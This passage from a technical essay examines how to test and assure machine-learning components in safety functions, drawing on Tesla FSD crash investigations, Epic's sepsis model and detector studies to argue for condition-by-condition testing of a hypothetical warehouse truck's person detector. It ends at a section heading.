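Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes the car while a driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating the system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

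NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles when it closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

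Tesla's public account was much more favourable. In April 2025 it told investors that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminated the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA did not yet know which cars had that capability. Tesla concluded from its analysis that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

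The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have left some crashes uncounted, and the nine do not show how often the system coped with glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, requests much of the missing information, including the monthly mileage in each driving mode, the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a list of the conditions the system cannot recognise. The crashes do show that the fault occurs in ordinary weather and light, which refutes any claim that the function works in all such conditions.

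### Labels and cues in a sepsis warning

In both driving cases, the conditions degrade the image. A component can also do badly on clear inputs if its developers trained and scored it against the wrong answers. The best-documented example comes from hospitals.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A score above a threshold alerts the staff. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

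Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent).

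Much of the difference came from the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The hazard is sepsis that they have not yet recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. The truck's developers would make the same mistake if they used recordings from human-driven trucks and labelled only the moments when the driver braked as demands. Whenever the driver overlooked a person, the recording would then be labelled as if the truck had no need to stop.

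The model also depended on cues that were missing early on, when hospitals most needed a warning. The first version took antibiotics into account, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before any treatment or medical tests for sepsis. In a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said the team suspected that some of the input data encodes a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. Such cues predict sepsis very well in old records, but an alert based on them adds little at the bedside because someone has already thought of sepsis by the time they appear.

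### A better successor and an uneven mix of patients

Epic's second version, from 2022, uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients in four American health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran a locally trained copy in nine hospitals without showing its scores to the staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without local training.

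| Version | Who measured it | Sample | AUROC per patient or hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | not given | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2021 | 38,455 hospitalisations | 0.63 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues | 227,091 stays, four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues | the same 227,091 stays | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 2 | Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 stays, nine hospitals | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
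| 2, no local training | Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 stays, three hospitals | 0.86 |

Independent results for the second version match or exceed Epic's, so performance need not drop much at new hospitals once the labels fit the purpose. The problem with cues is smaller but remains. Using the definition Epic used for training, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC did not change when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

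A model that ranks patients well can still need a different alert threshold at each hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds ranging from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40 per cent of its cases.

The mix of patients explains part of the spread between hospitals. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68 per cent of patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these had sepsis. A model can easily rank a very ill patient above someone who is about to go home. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, one in ten of whom had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. A hospital that mostly treats such admitted patients would probably have an AUROC closer to 0.75 with the same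 model.

Comparisons between hospitals fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues found the lowest values at the two specialist referral centres. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Similarly, a truck's detector can perform better on its test set than in use if most of the people in the test set are walking upright down a bright, empty aisle.

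The figures in the table are also calculated per hospital stay, whereas staff receive alerts hour by hour. Tuttle and colleagues repeated their analysis for individual predictions, checking whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC dropped to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour window, so the lack of local training may account for some of the drop. The effect of muting comes from the hospital's procedure, so testing the model alone would not reveal it.

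### Postures and places missing from the data

If a truck's detector overlooks people crouching beside a pallet, its training data may have lacked examples of them. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examined how this can happen. The researchers rendered simulated people in ordinary and unusual postures and tested a person detector that had not been trained on simulated images. It found 54.6 per cent of the standing figures, and recall was about 17 percentage points lower when the same figures were in unusual postures.

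People who crouch take up less height in an image, and smaller objects are harder to detect. But most of the gap remained when the figures were matched for height, so the posture itself made detection harder. People in these postures were also less likely to pass the quality checks on annotated images. These checks remove bad data, but if developers apply them to both training and test images, they also remove some of the people who are hardest to detect. The network is then trained on fewer crouching people, and the test includes fewer cases where it could miss them.

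The simulation does not measure recall in a real warehouse. Replacing the original standing human models with newer standing ones raised recall by about 17 points, a change as large as the one from posture. Comparing postures with the same human models is therefore more informative than any single percentage from the simulator.

Railways have a related shortage of data. Driverless trains on open lines would have to detect people on the track, but dangerous scenes are rare and researchers usually have to stage them. Because public data for railways lagged far behind those for roads, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) published *RailGoerl24*, a set of 12,205 images from a rail test centre in Görlitz, Germany, with 33,556 marked people. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that all the images come from one location,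 which limits their variety. Another collection has 22,302 images, but its creators did not mark the people in them. A test on those images would not count a missed person as an error, and would count a correctly detected person as a false alarm.

Bätz and colleagues collected 2,500 images from varied places and split them geographically, so that no location appears in both the training and test images. A detector that has only learned the background of a particular station therefore gains no advantage in the test. Truck developers could do the same by holding back all the images from one warehouse instead of a random share from every warehouse. Their test would then include at least one change of place, although it still would not cover postures or clothing that were absent from all the warehouses.

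### Equal scores from different networks

Networks that score equally well on a careful test can still behave differently outside the test data, because many settings of a network's internal numbers fit the same training images equally well. Suppose everyone in the truck's training images wears an orange vest. One network may learn to find orange patches and another to find human outlines, and both may score 0.98 on test images from the same warehouses. Only the second network detects a visitor without a vest. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score together do not determine which behaviour the developer will get.

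D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in random choices made during training, such as the starting values of some internal numbers. Their scores were nearly identical on ordinary test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

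The three cars in the clothing tests differed in sensors as well as software, so they cannot isolate this effect. The retina networks had no such differences. A truck maker who retrains the detector on the same images and gets the same final score therefore cannot assume that the new network will handle reflective vests or crouching people as the old one did. Test results for those conditions apply only to the network that was tested.

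### What a better test score can predict

Models that are more accurate on their original test data are often more accurate on other data too. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Existing networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, a large loss for such a small change. But networks that scored higher on the old test also scored higher on the new one, by an even wider margin.

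*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found the same close relationship for many types of network and many shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Plotting each network's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original test data, on suitably stretched axes, gives points close to a straight line. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. It is therefore common, but developers have to check whether it holds for a given change of conditions.

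This is good evidence that test scores have some value. If two candidate detectors score 0.90 and 0.97, the second is usually the better choice for a new warehouse. The improvements in AAA's night tests and in Epic's second version also show that developers can close performance gaps once somebody has measured them.

A network can exceed the truck's allowance of one missed stop in 100,000 demands and still fit the line on Miller and colleagues' graph. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in the truck's path wears reflective strips, and that a network always misses these people. This fault alone causes one failure in 1,000 demands, a hundred times the allowance. In a test of 10,000 demands, it would cause ten failures and lower the measured success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Networks with and without the fault would therefore be at almost the same point on the graph.

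The line is also based on networks that get at least a few per cent of their images wrong. Extending it to one error in 100,000 assumes that the rarest errors follow the same pattern as the common ones, and nothing in the data tests that assumption. Drawing the line requires images collected under the new conditions, and with those images developers can test their own network directly and see which people it misses.

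## Specifying the conditions of use and testing across them

Developers need a list of the conditions the truck's network will meet before they can test it in them. The list belongs in the safety requirements specification, next to the function's action and required dependability. "All specified conditions" means the conditions in that document, so a vague entry makes the claim untestable. For example, nobody can check whether a truck stops for people "in good lighting", but if the entry gives 50 lux at the floor, a tester can measure that level, place a dummy there and see whether the truck stops before contact.

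Makers of automated vehicles call much of this list the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they designed the system to operate safely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish it from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle may encounter, which are often broader. An ODD typically describes surroundings such as weather, light and traffic. A safety function also depends on the state of the equipment and on what people do to it, so its specification needs to cover faults, maintenance and misuse too.

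### A specification for the truck

*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German certification body DGUV Test, illustrates the detail required. It covers cameras that warn of people near construction and farm machines. It specifies light levels of 50 to 80,000 lux and excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. A test person takes up at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, standing or kneeling, and facing towards, sideways to or away from the camera. In at least ten more positions, an obstacle hides about a third of the person's body. The system must detect the person every time.

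The specification below is invented, but its light limit, vest colours and hidden third come from DGUV Test. Its temperatures are the truck standard's indoor limits, as TÜV Rheinland reports them. Its speed and load are typical of the industry. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) reports that most industrial trucks of this kind carry 1 to 8 tonnes at a top speed of 2 to 3 metres per second.

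| Condition | The truck must stop before contact in | Outside these limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 50 to 80,000 lux, including low sun through a dock door | Truck stops |
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C, with 40 °C for at most an hour | Truck stops |
| Floor and speed | Dry concrete at up to 2 m/s, wet concrete at up to 1.5 m/s | Site keeps the truck off ice and oil |
| Load | 0 to 2 tonnes | Truck refuses to start |
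| Clothing | Everyday and dark clothes, orange, yellow or red vests, reflective strips | No exclusions |
| Posture | Standing, walking, kneeling, crouching, lying | No exclusions |
| Partial hiding | Up to one third of the body behind a pallet or rack | Truck slows to 0.3 m/s at marked blind corners |
| Lens | Clean, or dirt over up to 5% of the view | Truck stops and calls for cleaning |
| Equipment faults | Lost, frozen or late camera image, loss of one brake circuit | Truck stops and stays stopped |
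| Maintenance | Brake pads worn to the replacement limit, camera newly replaced | Technician drives by hand |
| People and foreseeable misuse | Staff and escorted visitors, people crossing floor markings or looking at a phone | Site keeps the public out |

The truck's speed is lower on wet floors because it cannot stop from 2 metres per second on a slippery surface within 4 metres, the distance at which the network may first report a person. From 1.5 metres per second it stops in 2.7 metres, travelling 0.45 metres during the reaction time and 2.25 metres while braking.

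The truck can enforce the limits on light, temperature and load by carrying a light meter, a thermometer and a load cell, and stopping when a reading is out of range. But it can detect that someone is crouching only with the camera and network under test. If the specification excluded crouching people, the truck would have no independent way to detect that it had left its specified conditions, so the posture and clothing rows allow no exclusions.

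The specification should also cover the truck's operating modes. According to TÜV Rheinland's extract from the truck standard, a truck may travel at 0.3 metres per second with its person detection muted in a marked hazard zone. The specification has to state whether someone stepping out in front of the truck in such a zone counts as a demand on this safety function or is protected by another measure.

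### Two meanings of coverage

Test engineers use "coverage" for two different properties. A set of tests is complete if it includes every specified condition, and representative if it includes the conditions in the same proportions as real use. If one demand in a thousand involves reflective strips, a representative set of 10,000 demands would contain about ten that do, while a complete set might contain 500. Having 500 is far better for finding a weakness but would badly distort an estimate of the overall failure rate.

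The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned components for aircraft to show both properties. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) made completeness countable by computer. Their example is a neural network that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They divided each of its inputs into small steps, for example 100 steps of altitude difference and 60 one-second steps of time to closest approach. Across all the inputs, these steps form 55,296,000 combinations.

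The researchers then shortened the list. They reduced two inputs, the previous advice and the other aircraft's climb rate, to a single step each, which left 192,000 combinations. They also removed combinations in which the aircraft were too far apart in altitude to meet within a few seconds, or were already moving apart vertically and so not on course to collide. This left 76,416. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but those rows fell into only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6 per cent. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. The method lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

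The biggest cut is somewhat suspect, though. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, so the researchers gave its climb rate a single step. Tests of all 76,416 combinations would therefore never include the other aircraft climbing. A truck maker that had tested only on dry floors could likewise drop floor condition from its list and report complete coverage.

A combination also counts as covered once one data point falls into it, even if the network gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

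Complete or nearly complete data can still have the wrong proportions. A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), reports a check of altitude differences that filled about 90 per cent of the steps. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad bell curve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that grows quickly where the test set has almost no data but the target distribution does, was 1.04, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The target curve came from expert judgement instead of flight records, so even the bad score shows only that the data did not match an assumption.

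### Adding up the conditions

Completeness and representativeness come together when the PFD is added up by condition instead of by single demand. Divide all demands into conditions that do not overlap, and let wᵢ be the share of demands in condition i and fᵢ the chance that the function fails there:

PFD = sum of wᵢ × fᵢ

Tests within each condition estimate the failure chances, and records of real use estimate the shares. With invented figures for the truck, the sum might look like this:

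| Condition | Share of demands | Chance of failure | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in full view, ordinary clothes | 0.950 | 0.000001 | 0.00000095 |
| Kneeling or crouching | 0.030 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| Partly hidden | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 0.0000038 |
| Reflective strips | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The total is about 0.00101, and almost all of it comes from the last row. The first three rows, which cover the other 99.9 per cent of demands, add up to less than 0.000008. That is within the truck's allowance of 0.00001, but no improvement in those rows can compensate for the last one.

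The formula also gives the maximum failure rate for the repaired function on demands with reflective strips. The other rows leave 0.00000225 of the allowance. Dividing this by the share of demands with reflective strips, 0.001, gives a maximum failure rate of 0.00225, or about one in 440. This is a much easier target than one in 100,000, and developers could plausibly test it on a track.

Changes in how often each condition occurs matter as much as changes in the network. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 14 per cent of a self-driving car's scenarios are adverse in autumn and winter, and 9 per cent in spring and summer. If the car failed in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and never in others, its overall failure probability would be 0.00014 in autumn and winter and 0.00009 in spring and summer. A summer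 trial would therefore underestimate the winter figure by more than a third.

Making a separate claim for each condition takes many trials. Suppose a specification has 20 conditions, and an assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 per cent in all of them at once. One simple way is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion equally, which leaves 0.25 per cent for each condition. A function that fails 1 per cent of the time completes n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.0025 at n = 597. The 20 conditions therefore need 11,940 trials, all without a failure, compared with 299 for a single condition on its own.

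Even trials on this scale cannot establish that the truck meets its target of at most one failure in 100,000 demands. If the function failed on just under 1 per cent of demands in every condition, its overall PFD would also be just under 0.01, nearly a thousand times the allowance. The trials can still rule out gross weaknesses like the one with reflective strips.

Practical procedures use far fewer trials. DGUV Test's procedure involves about 86 trials in unobstructed positions if a tester tries each required posture in both outfits. If the trials were independent, a detector that missed one person in 100 would still have a 42 per cent chance of passing them all.

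### What each method can prove

Engineers can learn a lot about how the brakes perform across the permitted conditions by testing them at the limits. Stopping distance grows with speed and shrinks with grip, so if the truck stops in time at its permitted top speed with its heaviest load on the slipperiest permitted floor, it should also stop in time in easier conditions. Engineers test electronics in a similar way, at the highest and lowest permitted temperatures and under vibration and electrical interference.

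Networks do not follow such an order. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's night tests sometimes slowed for plain black clothing but never for reflective strips. A network that passes at 50 lux and at 80,000 lux may likewise fail at 500 lux. Developers therefore also have to test between the limits, especially where people's appearance changes. DGUV Test's procedure has a gap here, because the unobstructed test person always stands upright at the positions closest to the machine, where there is least time to react.

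Both this procedure and ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), a British test for farm robots, keep the machine stationary. In ARRNet's procedure, a person or dummy stands in or crosses the robot's field of view, and an outside observer records whether the robot reports a detection. Testers vary distance, angle, lighting, clothing and carried objects, and report the detection rate for each scenario and overall. ARRNet's procedure leaves stopping to a separate test. A good result in either procedure is evidence about detection, but the truck's developers would still have to repeat some of the trials with a loaded truck in motion.

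Fault injection covers the rows on equipment. Engineers deliberately unplug the camera, freeze its last image, delay messages to the brakes or disable one brake circuit, ideally while a dummy is in the path, and watch what the truck does. A successful trial shows that the truck handles that fault in that situation, but not how often the fault occurs or how the truck handles faults nobody thought to inject. Partial faults are usually more revealing. Software can easily recognise a black image from a covered lens, but a smear over one corner may hide a person while the rest of the image looks normal.

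Conditions also interact, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Lighting, clothing, posture and occlusion, with three settings each, give 81 combinations. Nine carefully chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, because there are 54 pairs and each test contains six. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage for learned components. Pairwise tests will reveal that a network fails on crouching people in dim light. If it fails only on crouching people with reflective strips in dim light, the nine tests have a one in three chance of including that combination, because they contain nine of the 27 combinations of any three factors.

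A list of settings leaves out time, so developers also build catalogues of scenarios. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds, for example a person stepping out from behind a rack. Developers first describe it in words, then give ranges for its quantities, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and then choose exact values for a test. They take scenarios from accident reports, near misses and hazard analysis. Testing against a catalogue can show that the function handles the known dangerous sequences, including those in which a person disappears behind a pallet and comes back. The catalogue does not reflect how often each scenario occurs in use, so the proportion the truck passes does not give a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

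Simulation lets developers run these scenarios thousands of times and try cases too dangerous for a real person. The results apply to the simulated truck, so someone has to compare the simulator with reality for each purpose. This is fairly simple for braking, where engineers measure real stopping distances at several speeds and loads and on several floors, and compare them with the predictions. Simulated images are harder to check. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, exchanging one set of simulated standing people for another changed recall by about 17 percentage points. A simulator with an error of that size can help find postures that the system detects poorly, but its failure rate can't be used to judge whether the system meets a target of one in 100,000. Developers should stage some of the same scenes in a real warehouse and compare results condition by condition,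 including conditions they did not use to adjust the simulator.

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof. For an image x in which the network correctly finds a person, the property to prove is usually of this form:

for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε, the network still finds the person

If the proof succeeds, it covers every image in that small neighbourhood, far more than anyone could test. With ε set at 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, it rules out failures due to slight sensor noise. But when the person crouches, thousands of pixels change by much more than 2, and nobody has a formula that describes all images of crouching people. The collision-avoidance network takes only a few numbers as input, so a proof over its entire input range is more realistic. Stefani and colleagues note that formal methods are exact but often scale poorly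 to deep networks. A proof about the truck's network would also not cover the camera, floor or brakes.

### How closely a test set matches real use

A representative test set would let developers skip the weighted sum and simply count failures. To measure how close a set comes to this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the total variation distance. If πₖ is the share of condition k in the tests and θₖ its share in use, the distance is

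D = ½ × sum of |πₖ − θₖ|

D is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when the tests and real use have no condition in common. If half of the truck's tests take place in dim light, but only a fifth of real demands do, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3.

Developers never know exactly what share of use each condition accounts for. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start with an estimate from experts or public statistics, weight it as equal to a certain number of observations, and update it with the conditions recorded in operation. They repeat the calculation with a low and a high weight and report D as a range. A wide range means the result depends heavily on the initial estimate and that developers need more records of real use.

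In their worked example, five two-valued factors, such as weather and time of day, combine to give 32 conditions. They generated 1,600 driving scenarios and included more of the difficult ones, for example by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight. D was still between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they took to mean the scenarios were highly representative.

That agreement is probably an artefact, because the calculation appears to use the test-set counts as the observations of real use too. The initial estimate has a weight of at most 20 observations against those 1,600, or 1.2 per cent of the total, so D could not have exceeded about 0.012 however unbalanced the tests were. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test sets and operational data often come from the same limited source, and plan to deal with this in later work. Their example, which they present as an illustration,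 explains the method but is not evidence that any real test set is representative.

If the chance of failure within each condition is the same in tests and in use, the overall failure probabilities can differ by at most the distance D. For the truck, a D of 0.0045 would permit an error 450 times as large as its whole allowance. A test set could leave out the condition with reflective strips and still be an excellent match to real use by most standards. If that condition occurred in one demand per thousand and the test set otherwise matched real use perfectly, D would be only 0.001.

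### Estimating performance situation by situation

*CUBICS*, a method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, keeps the conditions separate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations such as "rain, night" and count a component's successes and failures in each. They then weight the results by how often each situation occurs, much as in the formula for PFD, and carry the uncertainty along. With r successes and s failures in a situation, and their neutral starting assumption, the estimated chance of success and the uncertainty are

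estimate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. Both depend less on the starting assumption as observations accumulate.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that detects people in a public collection of American driving images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
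| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The foggy cases make up 22 of 24,650, fewer than one in a thousand. If the network had found all 22 people, its overall recall would have risen by only 0.0007. Nobody could therefore have detected the problem from the overall figure, however precise it was.

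Twenty-two cases are too few for an accurate estimate in fog, but enough to show that the network is much worse in fog than on a clear day. The formula for the estimate implies a plausible range of very roughly 0.1 to 0.4, or wider if several of these people appeared in the same image. When Herd and colleagues changed the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic, the estimate in fog rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the estimate for clear days hardly changed. There was only one case of a truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The method gives an estimated recall of 0.33 for this situation, with an uncertainty of 0.67, which marks it as needing more tests.

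For the warehouse truck, an assessor could use such a table to decide which situations to test in the next thousand trials. The method has some of the same weaknesses as the weighted sum. It assumes a constant chance of failure within each situation, so a higher failure rate for people in dark clothes could still go unnoticed within "clear, night". Ten factors with three settings each would produce 59,049 situations, most of them without data. Labelling errors also distort the results. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose and the difference between the two situations became harder to see. The table also counts people in images, not failed stops.

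### Conditions nobody listed

Herd and colleagues concede that their estimate, like every scenario-based approach, cannot account for situations that nobody has encountered or imagined. In a warehouse, someone will eventually carry a mirror across an aisle or wear a costume. An assessor might reasonably ask how useful a claim about all specified conditions is if no specification can be complete.

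One approach is to limit the conditions in which the safety function has to work. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, expects technical and organisational measures to achieve more on closed company premises than in public traffic. A warehouse owner can fence off aisles, repair lights and train everyone who enters. ISO's truck standard also has an annex on preparing the zones in which trucks operate.

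Restrictions work only as well as people follow them, so a locked gate is usually better than a dress code. If the owner bans reflective strips and 95 per cent of those who would have worn them comply, the share of demands involving people with strips falls from 0.001 to 0.00005. If the network always misses these people, this is still five times the truck's allowance. The ban might also make the warehouse more dangerous, because people often share the floor with manually driven trucks, whose drivers rely on the strips to see them.

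Developers can also search for hazardous scenarios they have missed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that a truck maker could adopt voluntarily, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It classifies scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, to identify unknown hazardous scenarios so that they can remove or control them. For the truck, they might interview the night shift, study near misses, search for failures in a simulator, and run the network on trucks that people drive without acting on its output.

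Developers can judge how far this search has come with an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The chance that the next demand will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of demands observed. If developers have logged 20,000 demands and six kinds occurred only once, the chance of a new kind is about 6 in 20,000, or 0.0003. This is 30 times the truck's allowance, so the truck would have to cope with at least 29 out of 30 demands of a new kind even if it never failed on a familiar one. The result depends on how finely the developers divide demands into kinds, and on whether the log resembles future use.

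The remaining option is to have the truck stop whenever it leaves its specified conditions. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a warehouse truck can usually stand still without harming anyone. Simple sensors can detect when light, temperature or load is outside the specified range. A person with a mirror is much harder to handle, because the truck would have to detect from the image itself that the scene is unfamiliar while it still has 2.6 metres in which to stop.

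## How monitors, second channels and fallbacks contribute to risk reduction

The limit of one missed stop in 100,000 demands applies to the truck's whole safety function. If a laser scanner on the same truck also stops it for people, or a checking program catches some of the network's errors, the network may miss far more than one person in 100,000. Someone then has to confirm that, when the network misses a person, the other parts stop the truck often enough to keep the whole function within the limit.

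ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance report published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI. The AI can be part of the safety function, like the truck's person detector. It can control equipment that conventional safety functions guard, like a learned route planner on a truck with a laser scanner. Or it can help engineers develop a safety function, for instance by writing brake controller code, which they must then verify like any other code.

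TR 5469 also sorts AI by how well engineers can verify it. If no known method can show that a component reduces risk enough, the report offers no way to use that component in a safety function. Such a component may still run the equipment if engineers isolate it so that it cannot affect the safety function.

The table gives four arrangements for the truck, with invented figures. The figures exclude the brakes, which all four arrangements share, so a brake failure defeats them all.

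| Arrangement | Risk reduction from the network | Risk reduction from other parts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network performs the safety function alone | 100,000 | None | A group of people the network always misses |
| Scanner guards a truck that AI steers | None | 100,000 | A person the scanner cannot see, or a way around its speed limit |
| Network and scanner can each stop the truck | 100 | 1,000 | A person neither can detect in time |
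| Checker can reject the network's output and call an emergency stop | 1,000 | 100 | An error the checker accepts, or a stop that comes too late |

If a network works alone, developers need evidence that it reduces risk by the full factor of 100,000 in every specified condition. If it works with a monitor, second channel or fallback, they need to show much less about the network but more about how the parts work together.

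### A conventional guard around a learned controller

Suppose the scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in the truck's path, and a short program with no learned parts limits the speed. With the 0.3-second delay and dry-floor braking from the earlier example, a truck that has to stop before a stationary object at distance d must keep its speed v low enough that

0.3v + v²/2 ≤ d

With 2 metres clear, the truck may travel at up to 1.7 metres per second, and with 1 metre clear, at up to 1.1 metres per second. The learned planner can choose any route and any speed below the limit. An assessor can check the formula, the scanner and the brakes without knowing how the planner works.

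The limit has to allow for the truck's momentum. A rule that only cut the power when someone was within a metre would be useless if the truck was moving at 2 metres per second. TR 5469 says more generally that limits on a controller's output rarely suit systems that respond slowly. It adds that if the limits are too tight, the learned controller behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit.

The assessor does not count the planner as reducing risk, but still has to confirm that the planner cannot change the speed limit or switch off the scanner. The planner also affects how often people need protection. If a new version sends the truck through busier aisles, dangerous failures per hour rise even though the safety function is unchanged.

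Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute that developed CUBICS, built a guard of this general kind for the Japanese company Hitachi. In the institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a simulated robot arm carries a workpiece to a target while a worker enters its space in various ways. The arm's motion planner learned by trial and error, which does not guarantee what it will do next. The engineers listed the ways the planner could go wrong and chose measures to protect, monitor or check it while it runs. They call the combined measures the AI Safety Envelope.

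In tests of the design across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and using all of them together increased it further, which suggests that they address different weaknesses. This is good evidence for combining the measures, but 10,000 scenarios are too few to show that a design meets a target as strict as the truck's. A system that failed ten times as often as the truck's target allows would still fail only about once in that many scenarios.

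### Two channels and their common causes

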